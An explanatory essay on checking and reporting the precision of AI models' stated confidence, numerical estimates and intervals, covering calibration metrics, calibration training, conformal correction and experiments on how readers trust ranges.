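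Psychologists normally calculate the ratio's denominator from performance on the task, but Dai and Wang's formulas calculate both parts of the ratio from stated confidence, using different cut-offs for "high" confidence. Changing the confidence scale can therefore move answers across a cut-off and change the ratio even if the model's self-knowledge stays the same.

Models also adapt poorly to unusual scales. When Dai and Wang set the range at 0–73, 71% to 83% of answers were still multiples of five. On a scale of 3–38, 9% to 21% of answers fell clearly outside the range. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 made every model's ratio worse, because the answers stayed bunched near the top.

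The best scale may depend on training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence better, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was then smaller with steps of one point than with steps of five (8.6 points against 12.1). On unfamiliar kinds of question, this advantage shrank to about one point. The finer steps hardly improved the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, so the case for a 0–20 scale applies mainly to models without such training.

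### A display finer than the instrument

To a metrologist, a 0–100 confidence rating looks like the reading on a kitchen scale that displays single grams but has a sensor that moves in steps of 5 g. If a model's confidence moves in steps of five points, JCGM's rule for a digital display gives a standard uncertainty of 5/√12, or about 1.4 points, from the step size alone.

Miscalibration is a far bigger problem. Gemini's confidence ratings of "100%" were 21 points too high on average, 15 times the uncertainty from the step. As with a faulty answer key, the remedy is a correction, in this case reading Gemini's "100%" as roughly 79%. But "100%" corresponded to 83% accuracy on MMLU and 75% on TruthfulQA, so a correction based on one kind of question can be several points off on another.

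A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for stating confidence. If the formats measured the same thing, their results should have been strongly correlated, and the researchers had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. Every pair fell well short, and one correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). On the 0–100 format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation that could correlate with other measures.

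The confidence percentage a model gives can change with the spelling of the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five small open models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence in a correct trivia answer averaged 11 points higher when the answer was in its standard form than when it was in another accepted form. When a right answer was paired with a plausible wrong one, the models gave both the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong one higher confidence in 22%.

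A model with its randomness turned off will normally give the same percentage every time it gets the same prompt, so its repeatability is excellent. Its reproducibility across formats and phrasings is much worse, and this limits how many digits of the percentage are meaningful.

### Comparing stated confidence with the share correct

To check a model's percentages, one needs questions with known answers, preferably a few hundred of the kind that users will ask, in the prompt format they will use. One then groups the answers by stated confidence, calculates the share correct in each group, and puts an interval on that share.

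Suppose the model that got 174 of 198 questions right had also stated its confidence each time. These figures are invented, and the intervals are Wilson intervals:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88 | 80 | 91% | 83% to 95% |
| 95% | 70 | 60 | 86% | 76% to 92% |
| 90% | 28 | 26 | 93% | 77% to 98% |
| 80% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36% to 92% |
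| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |

The model is overconfident when it states 95% or 100%, because both values lie above the intervals for the share of answers that were correct. It looks slightly underconfident at 90%, but that could easily be chance. At 60%, the share correct matches the stated value exactly, but this is almost no evidence of calibration because the group has only five answers and its interval includes both 30% and 85%.

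Papers usually compress such a table into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share right in group g − average stated confidence in group g|

where n_g is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. For this table it is 8.03 points, and neither decimal means much. Researchers often use ten equal ranges as groups instead of the separate values. The result is then either 7.2 or 8.0 points, depending on whether the software puts 90% in the top range or the one below. Sampling adds an uncertainty of about ± 4.6 points (k = 2), so "about 8 points, give or take 5" is a fair summary.

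Real data also show that calibration error can depend on how answers are grouped by confidence. From the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidences on MMLU, Dai and Wang calculated an error of 8.2 points with ten ranges of equal width and 5.1 points with ten groups of equal size.

Groups with few answers also push the figure upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on ten answers. It should get eight right, but by chance it will typically be off by about one answer, or 10 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in different groups don't cancel out. If every group were like this one, a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have an error of about 10 points.

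Such groups are common. On MMLU, Gemini stated 100% on about 661 of the 1,000 questions and was right on 83% of them, with an expanded uncertainty of 3 points, which is clear evidence of overconfidence. But about 85 of its answers were spread over 15 rarely used values, an average of fewer than six per value. Merging neighbouring values gives a steadier estimate of the share of correct answers but hides any differences between those values.

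A model that stated 88% on every question would have a calibration error near zero on this test, but its percentages would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Kim and Kang therefore recommend reporting a measure of ranking alongside the calibration error, as well as the prompt, the rule for marking answers correct and how the answers were grouped. Fan and colleagues' 64% and 77% are values of the usual ranking measure.

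### Are round numbers a fault?

People use multiples of five too, and for a good reason. Ulmer and colleagues point out that reporting 52 as "50" is normally acceptable because listeners take round numbers as approximate, but reporting 50 as "52" can mislead. A reported confidence of 90% may therefore be less misleading than one of 87%.

Justifying a confidence of 87% rather than 90% would take at least about 500 answers with that label. With fewer, the expanded uncertainty in the share that were right would be larger than the 3-point difference, even if that share were exactly 87%. Few models give 87% that often in any test.

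A model may write 90% simply because 90 is a common token, so readers can't tell from the round number whether the model has a rough estimate or none. Confidence shouldn't be rounded up to 100%, because that rules out error. A model that is right 97% of the time should give 95% or 97%.

Ulmer and colleagues leave open whether chatbots should round their confidence percentages, and the answer probably depends on who will use the number. A person reading one answer loses little if the software rounds to the nearest five points, and even less if the model is poorly calibrated. Finer values help a program that sorts thousands of answers, even when the last digit is unreliable, just as they do in raw data.

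Fan and colleagues measured this benefit for programs that accept only answers above some confidence threshold. When models wrote their confidence as text, the programs had 10 to 34 usable thresholds, depending on the model and subject. In one case, half the answers to coding problems had the highest stated confidence, so the stated values could not be used to pick out the most reliable tenth. Calculating confidence directly from the model's probabilities gave 372 thresholds in maths and 932 in coding.

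### Training models to state better percentages

Steyvers and colleagues trained models on examples of well-calibrated confidence. They asked a model each question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then converted each level of agreement into the accuracy usually found at that level, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. They also added a little random noise to the targets, which discouraged the model from memorizing a few fixed values. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 75 points to 4. Accuracy changed little across the tests.

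Another approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for badly judged confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At q = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is smallest when q = p, so honesty pays. Damani and colleagues also proved that the penalty gives the model no reason to prefer a worse answer.

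Wang and colleagues found a weakness in this method. A model can learn only from the values it tries, and one that nearly always writes 90 or 95 rarely discovers that 40 would have earned more. They first trained the model on examples with an equal number of answers at each confidence level, then applied the reward. This reduced the calibration error for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, including that of Damani and colleagues:

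| Study | Training | Error on familiar kinds of question (points) | Error on unfamiliar kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | None | 53 | 40 |
| | Reward for right answers only | 37 | 46 |
| | Reward with confidence penalty | 3 | 21 |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 34 | 47 |
| | Reward for right answers only | 32 | 52 |
| | Reward with confidence penalty | 14 | 31 |
| | Balanced examples, then the same reward | 9 | 18 |

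The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing the 3 with the 9 doesn't show which method is better. Within each study, rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, and the confidence penalty improved it.

Fan and colleagues calculate confidence from two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. The score is the probability of the first token relative to the second. Training can adjust this score directly because it is calculated, not sampled as a word. Among the half of its maths answers with the highest confidence, their model got 98.6% right, compared with 95.8% for the best method that used written confidence. Users would see the score only if the developer built it into the product.

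None of these methods removes the need for checking. The best errors in the table for unfamiliar questions are still 18 and 21 points, so a model that states 90% confidence could be right only about 70% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues also found smaller gains on medical and legal questions than on the subjects used in training. Learning to state its confidence did not reliably make a model better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. A hospital or law firm would therefore need to repeat the check on its own questions, and again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

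## Checking a model's numerical estimates and intervals

A confidence percentage suits answers that are either right or wrong. A numerical estimate can be off by 1% or by a factor of ten, so the check has to estimate how large the error is likely to be.

### Looked up, calculated or estimated

One answer often mixes three kinds of number. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many tonnes of coffee grounds a city's cafés throw away each year. The chatbot answers that the city has 640,000 adults, that 45% of them buy coffee from cafés, averaging 1.3 cups a day, and that each cup leaves 18 g of grounds. It gives the total as 2,459.808 tonnes. (All the coffee figures in this section are invented.)

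The chatbot looked up the number of adults, so the user can compare it with the published figure. It calculated the total, which the user can check by repeating the arithmetic. The other three inputs are estimates with no published value to check them against, so the user needs to know how far off such estimates tend to be.

A number can pass one check and fail another. The multiplication here is correct, but most of the digits in the total are meaningless.

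### How arithmetic adds digits

None of the chatbot's inputs has more than two significant digits, apart from the exact 365 days in a year, but their product has seven. JCGM's rule for products shows how many of them to keep. If a result y is the product of several inputs, the sensitivity coefficient of input x_i is y/x_i. Putting this into the formula for u_c and dividing by y gives

u_c / y = √( Σ (u_i / x_i)² )

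so for uncorrelated inputs one combines the relative uncertainties:

| Input | Value | Relative standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 640,000 | 2% |
| Share who buy café coffee | 45% | 15% |
| Cups per day | 1.3 | 20% |
| Grounds per cup | 18 g | 10% |
| Total per year | 2,459.808 tonnes | √(2² + 15² + 20² + 10²) = 27% |

With k = 2, the result is 2,500 ± 1,300 tonnes. When the relative uncertainty is this large, a symmetrical interval is only a rough approximation, because the true total is more likely to be 70% above the estimate than 70% below it. Multiplying and dividing the estimate by e^(2 × 0.27), or 1.7, gives a better range of 1,400 to 4,200 tonnes.

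A more accurate count of adults would leave the total's uncertainty at 27%, but a survey that established the number of cups per day would cut it to 18%. If the chatbot based both the share of buyers and the number of cups on a country that drinks more coffee, those two errors would add up to 35% and raise the total's uncertainty to 36%.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has the same rule against intermediate rounding as GLP 9, with exceptions for quantities that must be whole numbers, such as headcounts.

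### Repeating the calculation

Models also make arithmetic mistakes. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three model families on basic tasks such as adding, comparing and converting numbers. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 77% of the time on shorter numbers and 40% on longer ones. On the longer numbers it still got 65% of the digits right, so a wrong answer can look plausible. More reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on longer numbers from 63% to 85%, but used 21 times as many tokens.

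Newer models may do better, but users have little reason to rely on that when a model can run the calculation as code. They then need to check only the formula and the inputs.

### Digits that come from habit

Some wrong digits may come from the numbers in a model's training text. In many real datasets, small leading digits are more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with digit d is

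log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models seven kinds of maths problem whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and all six models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When that model made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

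To test whether this habit causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1. Across four models and four tasks, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of answers, but overall accuracy never changed by more than 1.4 points. On one task it corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers while accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so it must have made more answers wrong than it corrected. Shao and colleagues call the corrections causal evidence, but I'd want to see the same test with randomly chosen neurons, since any disturbance might correct some wrong answers. They don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the skew, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

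Models' other digit habits depend on the task. When models miscount the items in a list, more than half of their wrong answers are multiples of ten, according to *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026). In *One Size Fits None* (2026), which tested investment advice, 89% to 100% of the percentages models allocated without web search were multiples of five. With search, the share for the GPT-5.4 family fell to 63% to 69%. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models asked to pick a number tend to avoid round ones, and that this habit appears only after developers train them to follow instructions. The last digit of an estimate may therefore depend more on the type of question than on the quantity being estimated.

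### Asking the same question many times

The repeat test is a cheap way to find digits that mean nothing. One asks the same question at least ten times, each time in a new conversation with the model's normal settings, and calculates the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose ten answers to the coffee question are, in tonnes:

2,460, 2,250, 2,700, 2,100, 2,650, 2,300, 2,900, 2,520, 2,980 and 2,140

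The answers average 2,500, with a standard deviation of 307, or 12% of the average. A single answer therefore has a standard uncertainty of at least 12%, which makes even the hundreds digit doubtful.

The 12% is only a lower limit on the uncertainty because it measures repeatability. Suppose the city's waste company then weighs the grounds and finds 3,400 tonnes, more than any of the ten answers. Dividing 307 by √10 gives the average a standard uncertainty of 97 tonnes, but the average is 900 tonnes too low.

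The ten answers can agree and still be wrong because they share sources of error. They all come from one model trained on one body of text, and it may have used the same wrong figure for grounds per cup every time. Agreement between different companies' models is somewhat better evidence, but those models probably learned from many of the same documents. The test is useless at temperature zero because the answers will normally be identical.

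In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast the results of economics studies from the studies' published plans. The forecasts and errors are in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome being studied. When Vivalt sent GPT-6 Astra identical requests twice, its forecasts changed by 0.011 SD on average. Its average error was 0.098 SD, about nine times as large. Noise in the studies' results explains part of this error, but where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the mean squared error fell by only about 40%.

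### Testing the intervals that models give

A user can also ask for an interval. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called FermiEval to test whether such intervals are wide enough. It has 1,000 Fermi questions from a student science competition, half for adjusting the intervals and half for testing. Fermi questions, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³.

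The main models were small ones from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini), Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and xAI (a version of Grok). Each gave a lower and an upper power of ten for a stated level of confidence. Coverage alone would reward absurdly wide intervals, so Epstein and colleagues used the Winkler score, which also penalizes width:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses the answer

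where α is 0.10 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. For the pennies, an interval from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ contains the answer and scores 3. An interval from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² is narrower but misses by one power of ten, so it scores 2 + 20 = 22.

Intervals with a stated confidence of 99% contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference to how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's did so 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The prompt limited responses to fewer than 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The competition's answers are also approximate, so some of the misses may be due to errors in those answers.

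Epstein and colleagues suggest that each response reflects only part of the probability distribution that the model could infer from its evidence, which they call a "perception tunnel". If that part always contains a share β of the total probability, a 99% interval calculated from it contains only 0.99β of the total. With β = 0.65, and assuming the full distribution is well calibrated, coverage at the three levels should be 59%, 62% and 64%. These figures are close to the GPT-4o-mini results, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model writes intervals of similar width whatever level the user asks for.

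The tunnel theory is an assumption, but it suggests a remedy. One could ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the full distribution if the theory is right, though that distribution could still be centred on the wrong value.

They also calculated intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible power of ten. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%, so the written intervals had left out some of the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. Fan and colleagues found a similar loss in written confidence percentages.

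### What newer models do

Several later tests used stronger models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models a news search tool and 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models about health, personality and job statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources. Vivalt's study tested intervals as well as forecasts.

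| Test | Models | Stated confidence | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval (Epstein and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok | 99% | about 65% |
| Population statistics (Hobor and colleagues) | 11, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| News forecasts (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 11, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 62% to 79% |
| Study results (Vivalt) | 6, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 65% to 83% |

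The rows differ in their questions and confidence levels, so they don't show a trend. An 80% interval is easier to get right than a 99% one because the latter depends on rare surprises. Comparisons within the same test are more informative. Qin and Andriushchenko found better coverage in newer generations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1 had 65% coverage, while GPT-5.5 had at least 75% on the same questions.

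Vivalt could rule out correct coverage only for GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but the results came from at most 36 papers, so moderate overconfidence in the other models is still possible. The models also had detailed study plans, which a user with a casual question won't supply.

Models now widen their intervals when a user asks for more confidence, but not by enough. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, the gap between stated and actual coverage grew as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%. Asking for a specific confidence level still helps. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68% when it gave no level. Most models had over 80% coverage for answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% for answers above 100,000.

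Hobor and colleagues' very low figures may partly reflect the wording of their prompts. One prompt asked for the percentage of Germans with an extreme personality score and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey percentage, that phrase normally means the margin of error from sampling, which is much narrower than the uncertainty of someone who hasn't seen the survey. It would be clearer to ask for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

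### Correcting intervals with known answers

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, one can widen them by an amount that would have worked on past questions. This is called conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues' version has five steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, similar to the ones that users will ask.
2. Have the model give an interval for each.
3. Record how far each answer lies outside its interval. If the answer is inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
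4. Sort these distances from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by q.

Suppose a model gives intervals for 19 Fermi questions. Thirteen contain the answer, three miss by one power of ten, two miss by two and one misses by four. For 90% coverage, q is the miss at position 0.9 × 20 = 18 when the misses are sorted from smallest to largest, with intervals that contain the answer counted as zero. Here q is 2, so widening a new interval of 10⁵ to 10⁷ by two powers of ten at each end gives 10³ to 10⁹. The wider interval is much less precise but better reflects the model's past errors.

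If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the corrected intervals will contain the answer at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the original intervals were. The new question's distance is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is at least 18/20. A 99% interval needs at least 99 known answers, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list.

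On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the stated levels and cut the average Winkler score of the 99% intervals by 59%. Hobor and colleagues adapted it to quantities in different units by dividing each error by the width of the model's interval. If q is then 1.5, an estimate of 2,500 tonnes with an interval of 2,000 to 3,000 becomes 2,500 ± 1,500. The adapted correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Scaling by width makes sense because Vivalt and Qin and Andriushchenko both found that models tend to give wider intervals when their errors are larger.

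The coverage guarantee fails if the new questions differ from those used for calibration. You can't calibrate sales forecasts on trivia questions, and questions whose answers are in the training text will make the model's estimates look too accurate. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so coverage could be 98% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

When there are no suitable questions, a few real observations may help more. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of quantities such as average salaries with estimates from small random samples. Most models' average errors were no smaller than those from five observations, but combining o4-mini's estimate with a sample usually gave a better result than the sample alone. Newer models' estimates may be more accurate than those from five observations. For the coffee question, though, weighing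 a day's grounds at ten cafés would probably still be more useful than asking the chatbot ten more times.

### Checking figures against their source

A model can retrieve the right figure and still print the wrong one. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, from the World Bank, gives the example of a model that puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the bank's figure is 5.7%. Under PCN, the model attaches a tag to each number that links it to a record in a database. A separate program compares the two and shows a "verified" mark only if they match under a stated rule:

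- **Exact:** the values must be equal, as for a drug dose.
- **Rounded:** they must be equal after rounding to a set number of decimals.
- **Alias:** they may use different scales, such as 5,000 and 5K.
- **Tolerance:** they may differ by a set amount if the text includes a word such as "about".

A number that fails the comparison gets a warning, and a number without a tag gets no mark. The display program adds the marks, so the model can't produce one by writing "verified".

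The rounding rule can miss false precision because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. When rounding to one decimal place, it would accept 5.74% against a source value of 5.7%. When rounding to whole numbers, it would even accept 6.4%, since 5.7 and 6.4 both round to 6. An application should therefore also reject any number with more digits than its source.

PCN checks only that a number matches the linked record, so a sentence about 2023 could contain a verified figure for 2024. Solatorio also says that the mark doesn't mean the source is true. Growth figures are estimates, and PCN's records have no separate field for their uncertainty, although a data provider could add it to the general notes.

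### A rule for numbers in answers

These checks lead to a rule that developers can put in a model's instructions and users can apply themselves:

1. **For a looked-up number,** give the source's digits or fewer, with the source and date. Include the source's own uncertainty if it is larger than one unit in the last digit shown. A poll result of 52% with a margin of 3 points needs the margin.
2. **For a calculation from exact inputs,** such as a sum of invoices, give every digit that the user needs.
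3. **For a calculation from rough inputs,** keep all the digits until the end, combine the relative uncertainties and treat the result as an estimate.
4. **For an estimate,** give one or two significant digits and a range with its level of confidence. Leave out the range only if both ends would lead to the same decision. If the upper end is more than ten times the lower, give the range alone.
5. **If the evidence can't determine the quantity,** give no number and explain what is missing.

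Some models already do well at the last of these. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes data-analysis questions for which the only right response is to decline to answer. On the group of tasks that included these questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81%.

Under this rule, the chatbot's answer about coffee grounds would read:

> The city's cafés probably produce about 2,500 tonnes of coffee grounds a year, with a roughly 95% chance that the true figure is between 1,400 and 4,200. The number of adults (640,000) comes from the city's latest population figures. The share who buy café coffee (45%), the cups per day (1.3) and the grounds per cup (18 g) are estimates. The number of cups is the least certain, so a local survey of café customers would improve the answer most.

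## Presenting uncertainty to readers

A developer who knows that a score is (87.9 ± 5.8)% may publish only 87.9% because they fear that readers will trust a number less if it comes with a margin of error. Journalists and doctors often leave out uncertainty too, and some doctors worry that it will confuse their patients. Experiments suggest that a numerical range reduces readers' trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning does.

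### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The most direct evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the number was somewhat uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower".

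The table pools the four online experiments. It compares people who saw each kind of uncertainty with people who saw the number alone, in standard deviations:

| Effect on | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | about 0 | −0.21 |

The range made the number seem less certain, as it should, and slightly reduced trust in it. The verbal statement reduced both measures of trust more, perhaps because readers had to guess how far off the number might be. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range may seem precise enough that readers don't take it as a sign of incompetence.

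The fourth experiment was a preregistered replication with 1,050 UK adults and a more contested number, net migration from the EU. Again, only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the number. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

In the field experiment, BBC readers saw the unemployment rate in a live article as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had volunteered for a survey and already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness, so a less trusting audience might react differently.

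Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make people see it as less certain, so writing "around 88%" in a headline is no substitute for giving an interval.

Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. People may not have known what would count as a wide range for unemployment. This suggests that developers may lose little more trust by reporting an accurate wide interval than by reporting one that is too narrow. It also means that readers are unlikely to notice when an interval is too narrow.

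*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. It found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

Some people react badly to being shown uncertainty. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval on a graph confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information, while women with more education generally wanted to see it.

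Even the people who agree on a phrase to express uncertainty can also disagree about what it means. The National Academies cite a 1951 US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of the officials who had approved the wording asked the others what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or probabilities of 20% to 80%.

### When people prefer a single number

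How competent someone seems when they give a range may depend on whether people think the answer is knowable. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, a talk by Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), described an experiment in which 199 participants judged five people who each gave the total points in a basketball game. One answered exactly 203, and the others gave ranges as narrow as "200 to 205" and as wide as "140 to 260". Participants thought better of people who gave narrower answers when the game had already taken place, but preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide when it was still to come.

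Other studies in the talk had similar results. The more random an investment return, a builder's price or a climate projection seemed, the more people preferred a range to a single number (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43). Articles that made court settlements or weight loss sound random also increased people's preference for ranges, although some of these effects were only just significant.

Readers may wonder why a developer gives a range for a benchmark score when the number of questions the model got right, say 174, is not in doubt. Describing the score as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions probably helps, although nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

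People who use forecasts professionally may already prefer ranges. *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023) reports that sophisticated investors overwhelmingly found a company's range forecast more informative and credible than a single number. It also reports that companies often give single numbers when uncertainty is high, so a precise forecast isn't a reliable sign that the company knows more.

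A forecaster who shows uncertainty may also lose less credibility after a mistake. *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England working paper, found that when a central bank's forecast turned out to be wrong, the public's inflation expectations moved away from the bank's forecasts. They moved less when the bank had used a fan chart, which shades the range of likely future values.

### Tests with AI output

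Few experiments have tested how people react to uncertainty in AI answers, and they have mostly used confidence labels and percentages rather than ranges. The largest, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, some combination of these, or none of them. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

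Adding a statement of confidence to an answer did not significantly reduce trust, whatever its form. People trusted percentages slightly less than labels, by 0.13 standard deviations. The level of confidence also had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made about as much difference.

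Once people learned whether the answer was right, their judgement depended mostly on that. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and errors reduced trust more when the chatbot had shown high confidence. Overstating confidence may therefore gain a little trust at first but lose more later.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but it is enough to show that "85% confident" needs an explanation.

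People may respond more strongly to percentages when they can compare them. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people each judged two systems with different percentage estimates, and their trust was 0.70 standard deviations higher for the system with the better figures. Warren and colleagues' participants each saw only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with.

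Helping users match their trust to an AI's reliability doesn't always improve their decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. If two answers both have a confidence of 80% and one is wrong, the user can't tell which from the percentage.

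More detailed uncertainty information can make people less careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, a third saw one for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with an exact percentage for each.

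People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI more often. Those who saw a percentage for each step checked other sources less, for example by searching the web. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. Each group had only about 48 people, and the displays differed in how they calculated uncertainty as well as how they showed it. Still, a percentage for every word looks like another form of false precision, because it suggests that the system can locate its errors exactly.

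### Standard errors, intervals and shading

An evaluator can show the uncertainty of one score in several ways:

| Form | Example | What readers have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uncertainty | 87.9(2.9)% | A 95% range is about twice as wide on each side |
| Plus or minus | (87.9 ± 5.8)% | Whether 5.8 is one standard uncertainty or two |
| Range | 87.9% (95% range: 82.1% to 93.7%) | What the range covers |
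| Full distribution | A curve or shaded band around 87.9% | What the height or shading means |

A range next to the estimate seems the safest choice for general readers. In van der Bles and colleagues' third experiment, giving "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" in a news report about a fall in unemployment did not detectably reduce trust. Trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation when the report gave the equivalent "116,000 (±99,000)" or the range without the central figure. In the migration experiment, neither the range nor the ± sign significantly reduced trust, so the advantage may be small. The ± sign remains useful in technical reports, where readers may need the uncertainty for further calculations.

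Error bars on charts are easy to misread because they are often unlabeled. A bar of ± 2.3 points could be one standard error from a test with 198 questions or a 95% interval from a test with about 760. Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, warns in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that viewers treat bars of one standard error as almost certain to contain the true value. Such bars contain it only about 68% of the time, so Arawjo recommends using 95% intervals and always labeling them.

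That advice works for judging one score but not for comparing two. If the scores are independent and equally uncertain, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so requiring a gap between them is too strict. One-standard-error bars that just touch correspond to p = 0.16, so requiring a gap between those is too lenient.

When two models answer the same questions, Wang's rule of thumb is that error bars of one standard error just touch at p = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Checking whether these bars overlap therefore works fairly well for such models, but only by coincidence, so viewers can't rely on it. A chart meant to show which model is better should plot the difference between them with its own interval.

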